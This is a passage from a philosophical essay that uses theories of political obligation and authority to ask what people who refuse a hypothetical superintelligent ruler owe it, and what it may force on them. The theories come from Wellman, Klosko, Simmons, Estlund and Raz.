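Wellman's more general reply, which Klosko quotes from a footnote, is that citizens give up a lot but receive much more. The person who has to surrender a bus part gets a seat on the bus, which is worth far more to her. Once we subtract the benefits of citizenship from its burdens, the burdens no longer look unreasonable.

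Klosko answers that this brings back the paternalism Wellman wanted to avoid. Wellman had said that a state may not coerce someone merely because she benefits, but he now defends the coercion by pointing to her benefits.

This isn't quite fair to Wellman. Suppose that Beth fills Cathy's tank before she returns the car. The reason Beth may take the car is still that Amy would otherwise have died, since nobody may borrow a stranger's car just because she intends to refuel it. But the fuel reduces Cathy's loss, and it seems reasonable to count that when we ask whether the rescue burdened her too much. Wellman can count benefits in this way without claiming that the state coerces people for their own good.

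However, the fuel reduces Cathy's loss only because she has a use for it. If Beth had left two tickets to an opera that Cathy would hate, Cathy would be no better off, however much Beth paid for them. A complying refuser who rejects the ruler's authority might still welcome many of the things it provides, such as the clinics and clean water. Wellman may then subtract these benefits from her loss.

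He may not do the same for the rugged individualist, who would rather walk than ride. The seat is worth nothing to her, or perhaps less than nothing. The ruler can still take her bus part if the other passengers need it and she can spare it, but it has to judge the cost as if she got nothing in return. It might make her give a modest amount to prevent a famine, as it might a stranger who would never go hungry herself, but it could not also charge her for the ride. Some people would pretend to dislike the seat so they could contribute less, so the ruler would have to check whether they still rode the bus.

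Even a refuser who wants the seat may get less from the ruler than Wellman's reply suggests. He compares being a citizen with living in chaos, and by that comparison almost any tax is a bargain. But if she would otherwise have lived under New Zealand's government, she would have had most of the benefits of citizenship anyway, so only the benefits the ruler adds can be subtracted from the burdens it puts on her. A supporter who compares the ruler with human governments to decide whether it is necessary must use the same comparison to work out how much the refuser owes it.

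Besides taxing people, the ruler takes away some or all of their share in governing themselves. The refuser may mind this more than losing a third of her income. Whether the burden is unreasonable probably depends on how long it lasts. Losing a vote on crop disease for the eleven months of an emergency is like being without a car for an afternoon, but losing it permanently is more like losing an arm. People who would gladly have lent the ruler their power to fight the blight could reasonably refuse to give it up for good.

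## From permission to coerce to a duty to obey

Under Wellman's four premises, the ruler may send a machine to burn the refuser's potatoes if she won't burn them herself to stop the blight, but it doesn't follow that she ought to have burned them. Wellman acknowledges this gap in his half of the book he wrote with Simmons. He has argued against political anarchists, who think that states may not coerce people at all. A philosophical anarchist, who denies that people have a duty to obey the law, can accept everything he has argued so far, and the complying refuser is a philosophical anarchist in that she denies a duty to obey the ruler.

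Wellman derives the duty to obey from the same peril that justifies coercion. If Cathy is standing beside her car when Amy has the seizure, Cathy ought to hand over the keys. Perhaps each of us likewise ought to obey the ruler, because obedience helps rescue billions of people.

But Amy will die without Cathy's car, whereas people rarely die because one subject disobeys. As Renzo points out, a state needs collective obedience, which it can have even if a given person disobeys. Every state has tax cheats, for example, yet the courts stay open. The blight is unusual because one infected field can ruin the rest. More often, the refuser could ignore the ruler without endangering anyone, and a duty to rescue people doesn't seem to require acts that rescue nobody.

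### A fair share of the rescue

Wellman fills the gap with a principle of fairness. Suppose forty people who live on a hill are filling sandbags to keep a river out of a hospital in the valley. Thirty-five could finish in time, so no patient will drown if one person goes home. But she can leave without endangering the patients only because the others stay, and they would like to go home too. If she leaves, she wrongs them, because they have to do her share of a job that was as much hers as theirs. Wellman thinks people who disobey a state treat their fellow citizens this way. The state rescues people by coordinating what everyone does, and the fewer people comply, the more it has to ask of the rest.

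Fairness also limits how a person may choose to help. A duty to rescue seems to let her give to Oxfam, support another country's institutions, or help her own country in some way other than obeying its laws. Wellman answers that lawlessness is a special kind of danger, because people can escape it only by following one set of rules. That doesn't quite exclude the alternatives, since the rules would survive if one person chose differently. But they wouldn't survive if everybody did, so she can have this choice only while most other people don't. Wellman concludes that taking it would be unfair. Maltais (2014), in *Political obligations in a sea of tyranny and crushing poverty*, quotes him as saying that part of the sacrifice is "having virtually no say in determining how one must sacrifice".

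The people on the hill get nothing from the sandbags, but they have a natural duty to help the patients, and fairness only determines how they divide the work. This differs from the more familiar duty to make a return for benefits, an acquired obligation in Waldron's sense, which binds the man who draws water from a well he refused to help dig. So a refuser can't escape Wellman's argument by declining the ruler's benefits. Even a rugged individualist who wants no seat on the bus may have to do her share of rescuing the people who want one.

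### When the ruler needs little help

Nobody can owe a fair share of a rescue that needs no helpers. Klosko notes that a duty to rescue assumes that the rescuer's effort is necessary as well as sufficient. Subjects' efforts, taken together, usually meet this condition under human governments, which could not pay judges or police without taxes. A superintelligent ruler might run its courts and clinics with machines, and so might not need its subjects' help. If a machine builds a dam above the hospital, all forty people can go home without leaving their work to anyone else in the group.

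Most cases would probably fall in between. Suppose a region has a million adults (all numbers here are invented). The ruler charges each adult $300 a year for flood defenses and clinics, which would raise $300 million if everyone paid. Its machines have enough spare capacity to replace $50 million of that. If one percent refuse to pay, the ruler loses $3 million, the machines' spare capacity covers the loss, and nobody else pays more or gets less care.

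These 10,000 people were wrong to refuse. If everyone had refused, the machines could have replaced only a sixth of the money, and clinics would have closed, so the levy is necessary even though no single payment is. The people who refused also have no better claim to the spare capacity than their neighbors have. The fair solution is to lower the levy to $250 for everyone, including those who refused.

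If the machines could replace the whole $300 million, the levy would rescue nobody, however many people paid it. The withholding refuser would then have no share of a rescue to contribute. The ruler might keep the levy because it thinks people value what they pay for, but that isn't a reason of rescue. Her neighbors couldn't complain that she was treating them unfairly because they were still paying. If forty people are filling sandbags below a finished dam and one stops, she doesn't treat the other thirty-nine unfairly.

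Even then, the ruler might need some human labor. People can dismiss the ruler only if some of them still know how to run a power grid, which takes time to learn. If everyone's safety depends on having such people, and the training rotates fairly, a refuser who skips her turn leaves it to somebody else. Taking her turn would burden her far less than losing a third of her income, and she has more reason than most people to want the ruler to be dismissible.

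Now suppose the ruler gives each car a slot, so that cars in the same region cross the junctions at full speed in groups of a hundred. Almost nobody dies if all drivers keep to their slots. Then one percent of drivers, scattered at random, start to ignore their slots. The probability that a group contains none of these drivers is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 0.37, so roughly 63 percent of groups contain at least one. Even if only one driver in a thousand ignored the slots, almost 10 percent of groups would contain at least one such driver.

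Here a single refuser does make a difference, because whenever she drives through a junction in the wrong slot, she puts up to ninety-nine other people at risk. Her duty to keep to her slot is the ordinary duty not to endanger people. It doesn't depend on fairness, and it would be just as strong if the ruler needed nothing from her. The same is true of the duty to burn an infected field. As the ruler needs less from people, their duties to contribute money and work shrink, but they still have to follow rules that keep them from hurting each other.

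The complying refuser may say that this isn't obedience, since she would keep to her slot anyway. She is partly right. The ruler's decision changes what she ought to do, because she must use the slot the ruler gave her even if another would have been just as good. But a custom can do this too: if everyone in a village passes on the left, she ought to do the same, though nobody has commanded it.

The difference matters when she comes to an empty junction and can see that crossing early would hurt nobody. The duty not to endanger people gives her no reason to wait. Wellman could say that drivers often misjudge, that the junction is safe only if almost nobody decides for herself when to cross, and that she may not claim a freedom the others have given up. This is a good argument where rules can't be adjusted to each case. But a ruler that can see the whole road could give her a new slot at once.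 If it makes her wait anyway, her waiting protects nobody.

### Emergencies and permanent dangers

In his half of the 2005 debate, Simmons objects that Wellman's duty is no longer a duty of rescue. Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, takes up the objection and illustrates it with April, who sees Bob drowning in a swimming pool when nobody else can help. She has to save him immediately. Charity, by contrast, addresses permanent problems such as poverty and disease, and a person may choose between Doctors Without Borders and the American Heart Association. The danger of falling back into lawlessness is also permanent and affects everybody, so it looks more like an occasion for charity, yet Wellman wants it to produce a duty as strict as April's.

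A permanent danger can produce strict duties once people have organized to meet it. If the river threatens the hospital every night, the people on the hill need a rota to protect it. Someone whose turn is Tuesday can't come on Thursday or donate to a heart charity instead. Wellman's argument that everyone must follow one set of rules works the same way.

But a rota lasts only as long as people's help is needed against the danger, and whoever runs it has no right to tell the villagers what to plant. A human state can never finish its rescue, because it always needs people to help keep the peace. If a superintelligent ruler could keep the peace without their help, Simmons would have a much better case against a standing duty to obey, though people would still have to avoid endangering each other.

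Simmons had already made the point about individual differences in a 1999 article, writing that the problems of life without states "can be solved without unanimous participation". Maltais grants this but denies that residents may therefore decide for themselves whether, when and how to support the state. Some would misjudge what other people need, and powerful ones could threaten to withdraw their support to get better terms. A company that owned most of a country's water pumps, for example, might demand to pay no tax. Maltais's reply has less force when the ruler owns the pumps and doesn't need to bargain. It still applies where the ruler depends on people, such as the human inspectors who check its work.

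Simmons also disputes Wellman's claim that the benefits of citizenship offset its burdens. As Klosko develops the argument, a conscript gets the benefit of national defense whether or not she serves, so the benefit doesn't make serving any less of a burden. Wellman could answer that he is asking whether the whole arrangement, including her protection as well as her service, burdens her unreasonably. That may be enough to show that the state may conscript her. It is less convincing as an argument that she has a duty to serve, because serving would be a great sacrifice for her and would bring her nothing she would otherwise lack.

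### Famine relief instead of taxes

Renzo imagines that he secretly evades his Italian taxes and sends the money to people in much poorer countries. Italy survives, nobody follows his example because nobody knows about it, and the money saves more people than it would have in Italy. The duty to rescue seems to favor evading the tax, while fairness seems to forbid it. Renzo thinks Wellman's theory fails either way. If the duty to rescue prevails, people have to obey only when their obedience is necessary, which is not the general duty Wellman wanted to establish. If fairness prevails, then fairness justifies obedience, and Wellman has adopted a fair-play theory.

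Wellman probably wouldn't be abandoning his theory if fairness prevailed, because in his theory fairness divides up the work of a rescue, and without people in peril there would be nothing to divide. But it would be odd for fairness to prevail every time. If one of the forty people on the hill drops her shovel to pull a child out of a pond, the others can hardly accuse her of shirking. They could if she left to help another hospital in no greater danger just because she preferred it. Fairness can stop people from choosing among rescues that are about equally urgent, but it shouldn't keep someone from a much more urgent one.

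If the ruler needs the levy, then, a refuser can justify sending hers to famine relief only if the ruler is neglecting the famine. A worldwide ruler that was doing its job would have reached the starving people first, and her gift would pay for food that was already on its way. Renzo also mentions a citizen who could help his compatriots more through a charity than by paying taxes, and says this would mean only that the state was inefficient. A superintelligent ruler would presumably be less wasteful. If it was ignoring a famine, though, she could justifiably send her money there, as long as few enough people did the same that the levy's other work continued. And if the ruler could do all its work without the levy, she could justifiably keep the money and spend it on anything she liked.

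### Whose peril comes first

Renzo's other main objection is that a duty to rescue cannot explain why Italy puts Italians first. He thinks most of us approve of this, just as we would probably forgive Beth for driving Amy to the hospital before Diana, who is in more danger, if Amy were Beth's daughter. But Beth would then be acting out of a special relationship, which the samaritan principle does not take into account.

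Wellman replies that helping compatriots is less of a burden on us than helping foreigners, because compatriots contribute to the political stability we enjoy. Renzo answers that Italian taxpayers already have this stability, and most of them gain nothing more when Italy spends its welfare budget on Italians. Wellman also argues that inequality does more damage within a country than between countries. A sharecropper's right to run for the Senate is worth little if his opponent owns newspapers and television stations. Similarly, an inequality that is harmless between strangers may be oppressive between husband and wife. Renzo thinks limits on campaign spending would protect the sharecropper well enough. He adds that Wellman assumes a special relationship among citizens, although Wellman's theory explains only why they need a common government.

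Wellman's remaining suggestion is that people judge what they have by comparing themselves with their neighbors, so a poor person in a rich country needs more than a poor person elsewhere. Renzo imagines a country so rich that its poorest citizens own houses but lack the swimming pools that most others have. Renzo says Wellman's reasoning might require even a much poorer country to help these citizens before its own homeless people.

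Wellman could give up on welfare and defend only a minimal state that keeps order. Renzo compares this to being unable to decide whether Beth should save her daughter or the stranger, and concluding that she needn't save either.

A worldwide ruler would have no foreigners, so it would avoid most of these difficulties and reverse the effect of Wellman's replies. Norwegians and Malawians would be subjects of the same government, so inequalities between them would be the kind that Wellman finds most troubling. Renzo's objection would still count against favoritism within the ruler's territory. The ruler could not spend the levy on shorter waits at the dentist in regions that voted for the ruler while people starved in regions that didn't. It also could not rescue refusers last, since a person's danger doesn't depend on how she voted.

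Maltais agrees with Renzo that a natural duty cannot justify putting compatriots first without limit, but he thinks this counts in the theory's favor. If a state tells its members to support it because everyone's basic needs matter, and then ignores people abroad, its members have reason to doubt that this is why it taxes them. They may then redirect some of their money to outsiders, as long as doing so doesn't threaten the state's stability. Critics worry that this makes obedience too conditional. Maltais replies that Wellman's own theory makes it just as conditional. If a state could protect everyone but unjustly left the bottom tenth of society without security, citizens might be permitted or even required to disobey to help them.

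This reply applies directly to a worldwide ruler, which would have no outsiders but could still have a neglected tenth. The samaritan principle would support a refuser who broke the law to run a clinic for them. An argument that Maltais borrows from the philosopher Garrett Cullity would limit how much the ruler could ask of everyone else for their sake. We help people so that they can pursue their own projects, so it can't be wrong for us to keep some of our time and money for ours. Maltais admits that this doesn't fix an exact limit, but it does rule out a levy that would leave people with nothing except rescue work to live for.

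### What reciprocity adds

Klosko thinks the benefits people receive matter more than Wellman allows. He imagines Anne, whose fellow citizens work to provide the national defense that protects her, and Ben, who lives outside the area they defend. If neither contributes, Anne seems more to blame. Yet if the duty were simply to provide essential benefits to other people, it should bind Ben as much as Anne. Klosko concludes that Anne owes her fellow citizens something in return for what they do for her, whether or not she accepted it.

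But Ben differs from Anne in two ways. He gets no protection, and he lives outside the territory whose inhabitants have to follow one set of rules. Wellman could say that Ben's location explains why we blame him less. A better test would be someone who lives inside the territory and gets nothing she values.

Maltais describes a community that regards controlling infectious disease as an abhorrent interference with nature. Klosko would exempt people like this from contributing if they could show the state that their case was exceptional. Maltais asks why they should let the state judge this, given that they don't benefit. And if a third of the population shared their belief, exempting them all would expose everyone else to epidemics. We would have to insist that they comply for other people's sake, which is an appeal to natural duty.

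Reciprocity does seem to explain why a refuser who uses the ruler's clinics every week is more to blame than one who never uses them, even if both owe a share of the rescue. In an earlier article, Klosko himself suggests combining reciprocity with a samaritan principle, because reciprocity cannot require us to help people who do nothing for us.

Klosko's last example is harder to use against Wellman. Adam breathes clean air because his neighbors drive less and fit catalytic converters to their cars. He does neither, but the air stays clean without his help, so he is free riding without harming anybody. Klosko doubts that theories of natural duty can explain what Adam does wrong. Wellman's theory can, because it includes fairness. If clean air protects people from serious danger, Adam is leaving his share of that protection to his neighbors.

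Adam's case also shows how much Klosko's and Wellman's arguments rely on human effort. Klosko's duty of reciprocity is owed to people who have taken on burdens. If the ruler's machines cleaned the air and nobody had to drive less, Adam would not owe his neighbors this duty. He might owe the ruler something if it were a person with claims of its own and wanted something he could give.

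## What an explicit refusal can change

Neither Waldron's argument nor Wellman's depends on the refuser's consent. Waldron openly accepts this, and thinks a defender of natural duty must at some point insist, against Simmons, that an organization can bind people who never agreed to it. If he is right, refusing the ruler seems to change one's obligations about as little as rejecting the duty not to injure strangers.

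In most of life, though, a refusal obliges other people to stop. A surgeon, an employer or a suitor has to accept the refuser's no, even if what he offered was good for her. The ruler's defenders have to explain why her refusal should count for so little against a government, which claims power over far more of her life than any of these people do.

### Natural freedom

Simmons thinks it counts for just as much. His remark that people could not force institutions on him, however just, was about the Institute, but it reflects a general view about autonomy. *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism* (Fives 2022) traces this view through four decades of Simmons's work. Like Locke, Simmons holds that everyone is born free of any duty to obey other people, and that only a person's own actions can change this. His ideal is a society that treats each person, as fully as possible, as "a self-governing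 equal". Other people may control her when this is necessary to respect someone else's autonomy. On that principle, the ruler may stop the obstructing refuser from locking up its inspectors, but Fives infers that nobody may control her merely to correct an unfair distribution of wealth.

This view can explain why rejecting a ruler can have an effect even though rejecting the duty not to injure strangers has none. The duty not to injure a stranger gives the stranger no power to decide what the refuser does tomorrow. A duty to obey would let the ruler keep creating new duties for her, and it is more natural to think that she should have a say in that. Kantians reply that she imposes duties on others whenever she fences a field, but this reply applies only to the extent that she makes claims on them.

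Simmons is a moderate philosophical anarchist. Robert Paul Wolff goes further and claims that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, as Gur (2024) explains in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*. On this view, someone who obeys a law whatever she thinks of it has given up her responsibility for deciding what to do. Wolff's argument seems to apply to the nine in ten as well, because they would be giving up the same responsibility if they did things merely because the ruler ordered them.

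Simmons thinks that a government can have authority, but that we have to check case by case whether it does. He finds that existing states lack authority over most of their citizens, because only a few people, such as naturalized citizens, have consented. The ruler would meet this test far better than any existing state. Unlike Rawls, Simmons thinks that people can bind themselves to an unjust government by freely consenting to it, although the government's injustice may outweigh their obligation. He also allows that a government can have authority over some of its subjects and not others, so he could say that the ruler has authority over the people who voted yes but not over the refuser.

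### Whether only autonomy matters

Fives objects that Simmons criticizes Rawls for relying on justice alone but then makes autonomy the only ground of authority, and he cites Simmons's own books against this view. In 1979 Simmons called it a mistake to assume that political obligation has a single ground, and noted that Socrates gave at least three: the state was good, it had benefited him, and he had tacitly agreed to obey it. By 2005 Simmons thought that actual consent was the only possible ground. Yet in later work on territory he writes that a state's claims depend on how its institutions are structured now, as well as on how it acquired control. For Native Americans, whom the state took in by conquest, Simmons says that just institutions today should have priority over righting the original wrong. Fives concludes that distributive justice can give a government authority even without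 consent.

This goes further than the evidence supports. Americans may owe Native American children better schools without owing obedience to the government that runs the schools. Simmons can agree that justice matters, and even that it is sometimes more urgent than consent, but deny that it gives anyone a right to command. He already distinguishes between a government's good qualities, which may be reasons to support it, and its relationship with a particular person, which could give it authority over her. He could therefore hold that autonomy is the only ground of authority while accepting that other things matter too.

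This reply has a drawback for the refuser. If autonomy is one value among several, the ruler may wrong her by governing her against her will, and it may still be right to tolerate the wrong. Simmons himself says that coercion without authority is not always bad enough to "justify risking the widespread misery and upheaval" that might follow from ending it. Even if the refuser proves that the ruler has no authority over her, she has not yet given anyone a reason to end its rule.

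### Refusals that do not count

Estlund has a more direct answer to Simmons, which is that a wrongful refusal may be void. Consent theorists agree that consent has to meet certain standards, so that a promise made at gunpoint does not bind, but they let a refusal succeed however bad the reasons for it. Estlund sees no obvious justification for this difference. In his best-known example, a flight attendant is trying to help the injured after a plane crash. She tells an able-bodied passenger that she needs him to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund thinks it was wrong of him not to agree, so his refusal is void and he is under her authority just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent. The attendant would have the same authority if she had never asked, because the passenger could not have escaped it by saying no.

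Sreenivasan objected that whatever makes it wrong to refuse might create the duty by itself. Estlund replies that one fact can help explain another even if something deeper explains them both. If a spark lights a fuse that sets off a firework, the fuse is still part of the explanation. He adds that because refusals so often succeed, mentioning that one failed is informative. If a man could prevent baldness in everyone but himself, that exception would help explain why he was bald.

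Estlund's reply shows that the void refusal could be part of the explanation, but not that we need it. Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, argues that every account on which authority can exist without agreement fails. He begins with a leader who seizes control of a group in great danger. The others ought to do as she says because she is telling them to do the right things. By Occam's razor, we should not assume more than we need to explain something. The passenger's duty to help the injured already explains why he ought to hold a bandage where the attendant points, if that is the best way to help. We do not have to suppose that the attendant also has authority over him. Her authority would make a difference mainly when her order was a poor one, and a superintelligent ruler would presumably give few of those.

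Edmundson (2011) makes a different objection. He argues that no theory of political obligation based on consent keeps enough of the special virtues consent has in everyday life to succeed. One of those virtues is surely that consent leaves a decision to the person it affects. A theory on which a refuser is bound as if she had said yes does not leave the decision to her. Estlund does not really dispute this. He calls the distinctive part of his view "anti-voluntarist", because it takes away the effect of a choice when the choice is wrong.

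Estlund also admits that many wrongful refusals still take effect. Suppose your dog is in your neighbor's yard, and your neighbor won't let you in because he enjoys annoying you. He is acting badly, but if the dog is safe and will soon come out by itself, you probably still have to stay off his land. A refusal of a kiss certainly still takes effect even if it is made out of spite. Estlund suggests that people have a stronger interest in controlling what others may do to them than in avoiding duties. He acknowledges that he has not explained which wrongful refusals are void, or why a refusal to pay heavy taxes would be void while a refusal of a gentle touch remains effective.

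Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that Estlund separates the power to create duties from the permission to enforce them. If Estlund is right, the refuser might have a duty to obey an order that the ruler may not force on her. A void refusal would settle only whether she has the duty, not whether the ruler may enforce it.

### Wrong or merely imprudent

Even if Estlund's theory is sound, it binds the refuser only if her refusal was morally wrong, and many foolish refusals are not. A woman who turns down a brilliant financial adviser may retire poor, but she wrongs nobody. The passenger's refusal is wrong because people are bleeding, the attendant is organizing the help they need, and he could give an hour of his time with little sacrifice.

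Refusing to let the ruler direct the burning of blighted fields is like the passenger's refusal, at least if nobody else can stop the blight, while refusing to let it choose her diet is like turning down the adviser. But the founding vote covered everything at once. If the attendant had asked the passenger to obey her in all matters for the rest of his life, he could have refused without doing wrong, though refusing her that night would still have been wrong. Estlund expects authority to be limited in scope, so he could likewise treat the refuser's single no as void for the blight and valid for her diet.

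A refuser's circumstances matter too. Estlund imagines that Jen has promised to help Len clean the garage some Saturday soon, and that he now asks her to do it tomorrow under his direction. Whether she would be wrong to refuse depends partly on her other plans. Similarly, a refuser whose village has shared its river fairly for three centuries has a reason to decline the ruler's water board that a newcomer in a badly run city lacks.

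It is harder to say what the complying refuser has done wrong. After a crash, a passenger who tells the attendant "I'll hold the bandage, but I don't take orders from you" still helps the injured. His refusal does leave her unsure whether he will do the next thing she asks, which she may need to know. A ruler that could accurately predict the complying refuser's behavior would not need her to accept its authority for that reason. As long as the refuser does what other people's safety requires, her refusal seems to deprive nobody of anything, and it is hard to see why she would have a duty to accept the ruler's authority.

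Supporters of the ruler might say that everyone ought to accept whoever would govern best. In a dissertation critical of Estlund, Hall argues that normative consent, if it worked at all, would bind people to the epistemically best procedures rather than to democratic ones. That is a problem for Estlund, who meant to defend democracy, but it would help the ruler's supporters. In his *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, however, Estlund also defends a broadly Rawlsian "general acceptability requirement". A claim to rule on grounds of superior wisdom would then have to be acceptable to people with reasonable doubts about it. This helps the refuser, but her case then depends on public justification rather than on whether her refusal was wrong.

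### Decisions that belong to the refuser

Raz pays less attention to whether a person has refused than to what the authority is deciding. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how subjecting one's will to another's could be justified. His answer is the service conception, which requires an authority to help people act on reasons they already have.

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out two further requirements. The first is that the authority must base its orders on its own attempt to weigh those same reasons. The second, the independence condition, is that the matter must be one in which acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

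A pharmacologist may know more about drugs than a human government's health ministry, and on Raz's view the ministry may then have no authority over her about drugs. A superintelligent ruler would know more than any pharmacologist. If it also weighed people's reasons honestly, only the independence condition would limit its authority. Critics have long complained that Raz's theory justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) answers one version of the complaint by noting that Raz limits what an authority may decide, though "reluctantly and equivocally". Nearly all the restrictions on a superintelligent ruler's authority would have to come from those limits.

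Raz's main reason for the independence condition is the value of autonomy, by which he means that people partly create their own moral world through the projects and relationships they choose. Suppose a young woman could become a cellist or a botanist, and the ruler predicts that botany would suit her better. Which one she commits to now will partly determine what she has reason to do in ten years. Marriage and religion are similar. The ruler might find her a more compatible husband than she would find on her own, but most people want their spouse to have chosen them. By contrast, deciding for herself whether a bridge is safe would add almost nothing to her life, and a mistake could kill other people.

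The withdrawing refuser's medicine raises both kinds of question. The ruler can answer the factual question of whether it would lengthen her life much better than she can. But whether two more years are worth constant nausea depends on what she wants to do with them. If the ruler tells her what the medicine will do and leaves the decision to her, its much greater wisdom does her no harm.

Whether a more capable ruler could take over these decisions depends on why they are hers. Suppose she would pick work that suited her seven times in ten, and the ruler would succeed ninety-nine times in a hundred. If deciding for oneself is one good to weigh against good results, a wide enough gap would justify letting the ruler decide, and a better ruler would leave her fewer decisions. If her choosing is part of what makes the result good, the ruler cannot produce that result by choosing for her, however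 clever it is. Raz's condition, as Kirby states it, seems to allow the weighing. Even so, the ruler should not weigh each decision separately. Someone might lose little by letting it choose any one of her breakfast, her route to work or her evening's reading, and still have no life of her own if it chose all of them.

These limits protect yes voters and no voters equally. Raz gives consent only a small role. Consent can express trust in a government that already has authority, and it can give authority to one that would otherwise just fall short. In the second case, a ruler might have authority over its willing subjects but not over the refuser. In all other cases, her refusal changes nothing in Raz's theory.

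### Refusers who think the ruler is unjust

Suppose two sisters, Ruth and Nora, refuse to register their wells. Ruth thinks the ruler's order is just but wants no part in it. Nora, after careful thought, believes it is unjust. To justify her refusal, Ruth needs Simmons's view of autonomy, or something like it, because Rawls and Waldron hold that a just institution can bind her without her agreement. Nora can accept everything Rawls and Waldron say about just institutions and deny that the ruler's is one.

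If Nora is right, their arguments give neither sister a duty to comply. If she is wrong, she has the duty and doesn't know it. The duty does not depend on her agreement, and it does not obviously depend on her beliefs either. We might not blame her for refusing, just as we might not blame someone who had honestly forgotten a debt, but that person would still owe the money.

There is also a reason not to let sincere disagreement release people from the duty to obey. Kant's neighbors need a common judge because each honestly thinks he is in the right. If honest disagreement canceled the duty to accept the judge's decisions, the duty would disappear where people needed it. In one of the essays Kirby discusses, Raz makes a similar point about Nazis and religious extremists, calling them "the people we need a government to control". But this argument for controlling them does not by itself show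 that they have a duty to obey, and Nora is not an extremist.

Kirby finds Raz inconsistent about people like her. In the essay about extremists, Raz says that a constitution based on sound principles is legitimate even if some of its subjects mistakenly dispute it. Elsewhere he says that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they cannot reliably use it to act on their reasons. He tries to reconcile the two by saying that anyone with normal capacities could "in principle" see that a justified principle is justified. Kirby asks us to suppose that the libertarian Robert Nozick was right about politics, and that Rawls investigated the matter thoroughly and still could not believe it. Rawls might have been convinced if he had held different beliefs, but Kirby thinks this means only that he would have been convinced if he had been someone else, and that by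 this standard even a dog would count as able to be convinced.

Both of Raz's positions raise problems for superintelligent rule. If people must be able to know that a ruler helps them do what they have reason to do, then a ruler too complicated for anyone to assess has no authority, even over people who trust it. If they need not be able to know this, Nora may have a duty to follow a government that still seems unjust to her after an honest inquiry. Raz answers Wolff by saying that people who accept an authority keep their autonomy because they use their own judgment in recognizing it. He could not give Nora that answer, because she has judged that she should not recognize the ruler.

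Even if Nora has to accept rulings about her well that she thinks are mistaken, she does not have to accept the ruler's judgment that its rule is just. If many refusers like her still thought its rule unjust after hearing the ruler's best reasons, that would be some evidence that the ruler had failed to justify it to reasonable people. Ruth's refusal is not evidence of this, because she has no complaint about the ruler's justice.

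### What the refuser still owes other people

Even if the refuser has no duty to obey the ruler, an act the ruler forbids can still be wrong. Simmons distinguishes what a person has an obligation to do from what she ought to do. Dr. Jones, for example, has promised to speak at a medical dinner on Saturday, but on Friday he learns that an epidemic has struck a nearby town. He has an obligation to give the speech, but he ought to go to the town. Similarly, the refuser may have no obligation to obey an order even when she ought to do what it requires. Simmons thinks people without political obligations still have the duties they owe one another as persons.

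Senor replies in *What If There Are No Political Obligations?* that Simmons underestimates how much would change. He imagines Jane, an anarchist who avoids the state's benefits where she reasonably can and refuses to pay tax. The state eventually jails her. Senor argues that if she had no duty to pay, the state had no right to demand the money and jailing her was unjust. A state that treats everyone this way is not just, so the natural duty of justice cannot require anyone to support it. If he were right, a ruler that forced refusers to obey without authority over them would lose its claim to everyone else's support too.

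Senor moves too quickly from the absence of a duty to the injustice of coercion. The port doctor could lock up the immune traveler without wronging her, whether or not she had a duty to stay. Senor also objects that if a government may punish people without having authority over them, so may anyone else. A car thief might then find his victim, the police, some vigilantes and a representative of the Boy Scouts at his door, all wanting to punish him. Waldron's requirement that an institution be singled out answers this well, because it gives the others a reason to leave the thief to the police even if he never agreed to anything.

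Simmons also suggests that people have some reason to obey because others have made plans that depend on their obedience. A government, for example, sets its budget expecting people to pay. Senor answers that upsetting plans is not always wrong. In the 1960s Edmund Gettier upset the plans of many philosophers by publishing a short paper that refuted the standard definition of knowledge, and he did nothing wrong. Jane may think she too is correcting an error.

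If the withholding refuser says from the beginning that she won't pay, the ruler can plan without her money, and nobody can complain that she misled them. Someone who takes a job as an inspector and then stops work without warning has no such defense. But giving notice changes only what other people expect. After the obstructing refuser announces that she rejects the ruler, patients still need electricity, and she still has a duty not to endanger them, because that duty never came from the ruler's orders.

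If her refusal matters because each person should decide whom to obey, then so does the acceptance of those who said yes to the ruler. If she wrecked the ruler's work, she would take away a government they had chosen, and Simmons's argument for leaving her alone gives her no right to do that.

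## What may and may not be forced on refusers

The refuser may not wreck what the nine in ten have chosen, but they and their ruler are also limited in what they may do to her. Those limits depend on what justifies coercing her. Beth, for example, may not keep Cathy's car once Amy is safe, because the justification for taking it was to rescue Amy.

Wellman's argument from rescue puts four limits on anything the ruler forces on a person:

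1. The peril must be serious, and it must threaten somebody else.
2. The measure must be necessary, meaning that nothing gentler would remove the peril.
3. It must not cost her unreasonably much.
4. She must not have to carry more than her fair share of the burden.

These limits apply to each order separately. A town may need its fire brigade, but the firefighters still shouldn't break down a door when they have the key.

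Under Rawls's theory of justice, a government may limit a basic liberty, such as freedom of speech, only to protect that liberty or another basic one. A limit that reduces a liberty equally for everyone must strengthen the whole system of liberty they share. A limit that leaves some people with less liberty than others must be acceptable to those with less. Regulating a liberty is different from restricting it, so the ruler may ask refusers to march on Sunday, when the roads are empty, but may not forbid them to march for its dismissal.

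If a measure fails the rescue test, the ruler may look for another justification, but a measure that restricts a basic liberty without protecting liberty is not permitted under Rawls's theory of justice. A ruler that imposes such a measure anyway makes its order less just, and so weakens everyone's duty to support that order.

### Conscience and forecasts that nobody can check

Rawls protects liberty of conscience even more strictly. A government may limit this liberty only when it reasonably expects that public order would otherwise suffer. The evidence and reasoning behind that expectation must be "acceptable to all", which covers ordinary observation and uncontroversial science. The harm must also be "reasonably certain or imminent", and even a probable harm may not be enough.

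Thomas Aquinas defended executing heretics by arguing that corrupting the faith, which gives life to the soul, is worse than forging money, a crime already punished by death. Nobody can establish his premise by methods that everyone shares. Rousseau refused to tolerate churches that taught that outsiders were damned, because he thought their members could never live in peace with people they believed God hated. This was at least a claim about public order, but Rawls replies that experience has not borne it out, and that a plausible psychological argument is not enough without support from experience.

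A hypothetical sect of 40,000 people teaches that nobody should own a thinking machine. The ruler predicts that the sect will start a war in twenty years if its schools stay open, but cannot explain the prediction in terms that any human can follow. May the ruler close the schools?

A superintelligent ruler might be able to justify forcing something on refusers even if nobody can check its reasoning. Few people can check the calculations behind a tide table, but they trust it because they can see that the tides match it. Similarly, if the ruler has published 5,000 flood forecasts and 4,990 of them came true, people have ordinary evidence that the next one is probably right. The ruler could cite that record to a monastery whose burial ground it has to dig up for a levee that will protect the town.

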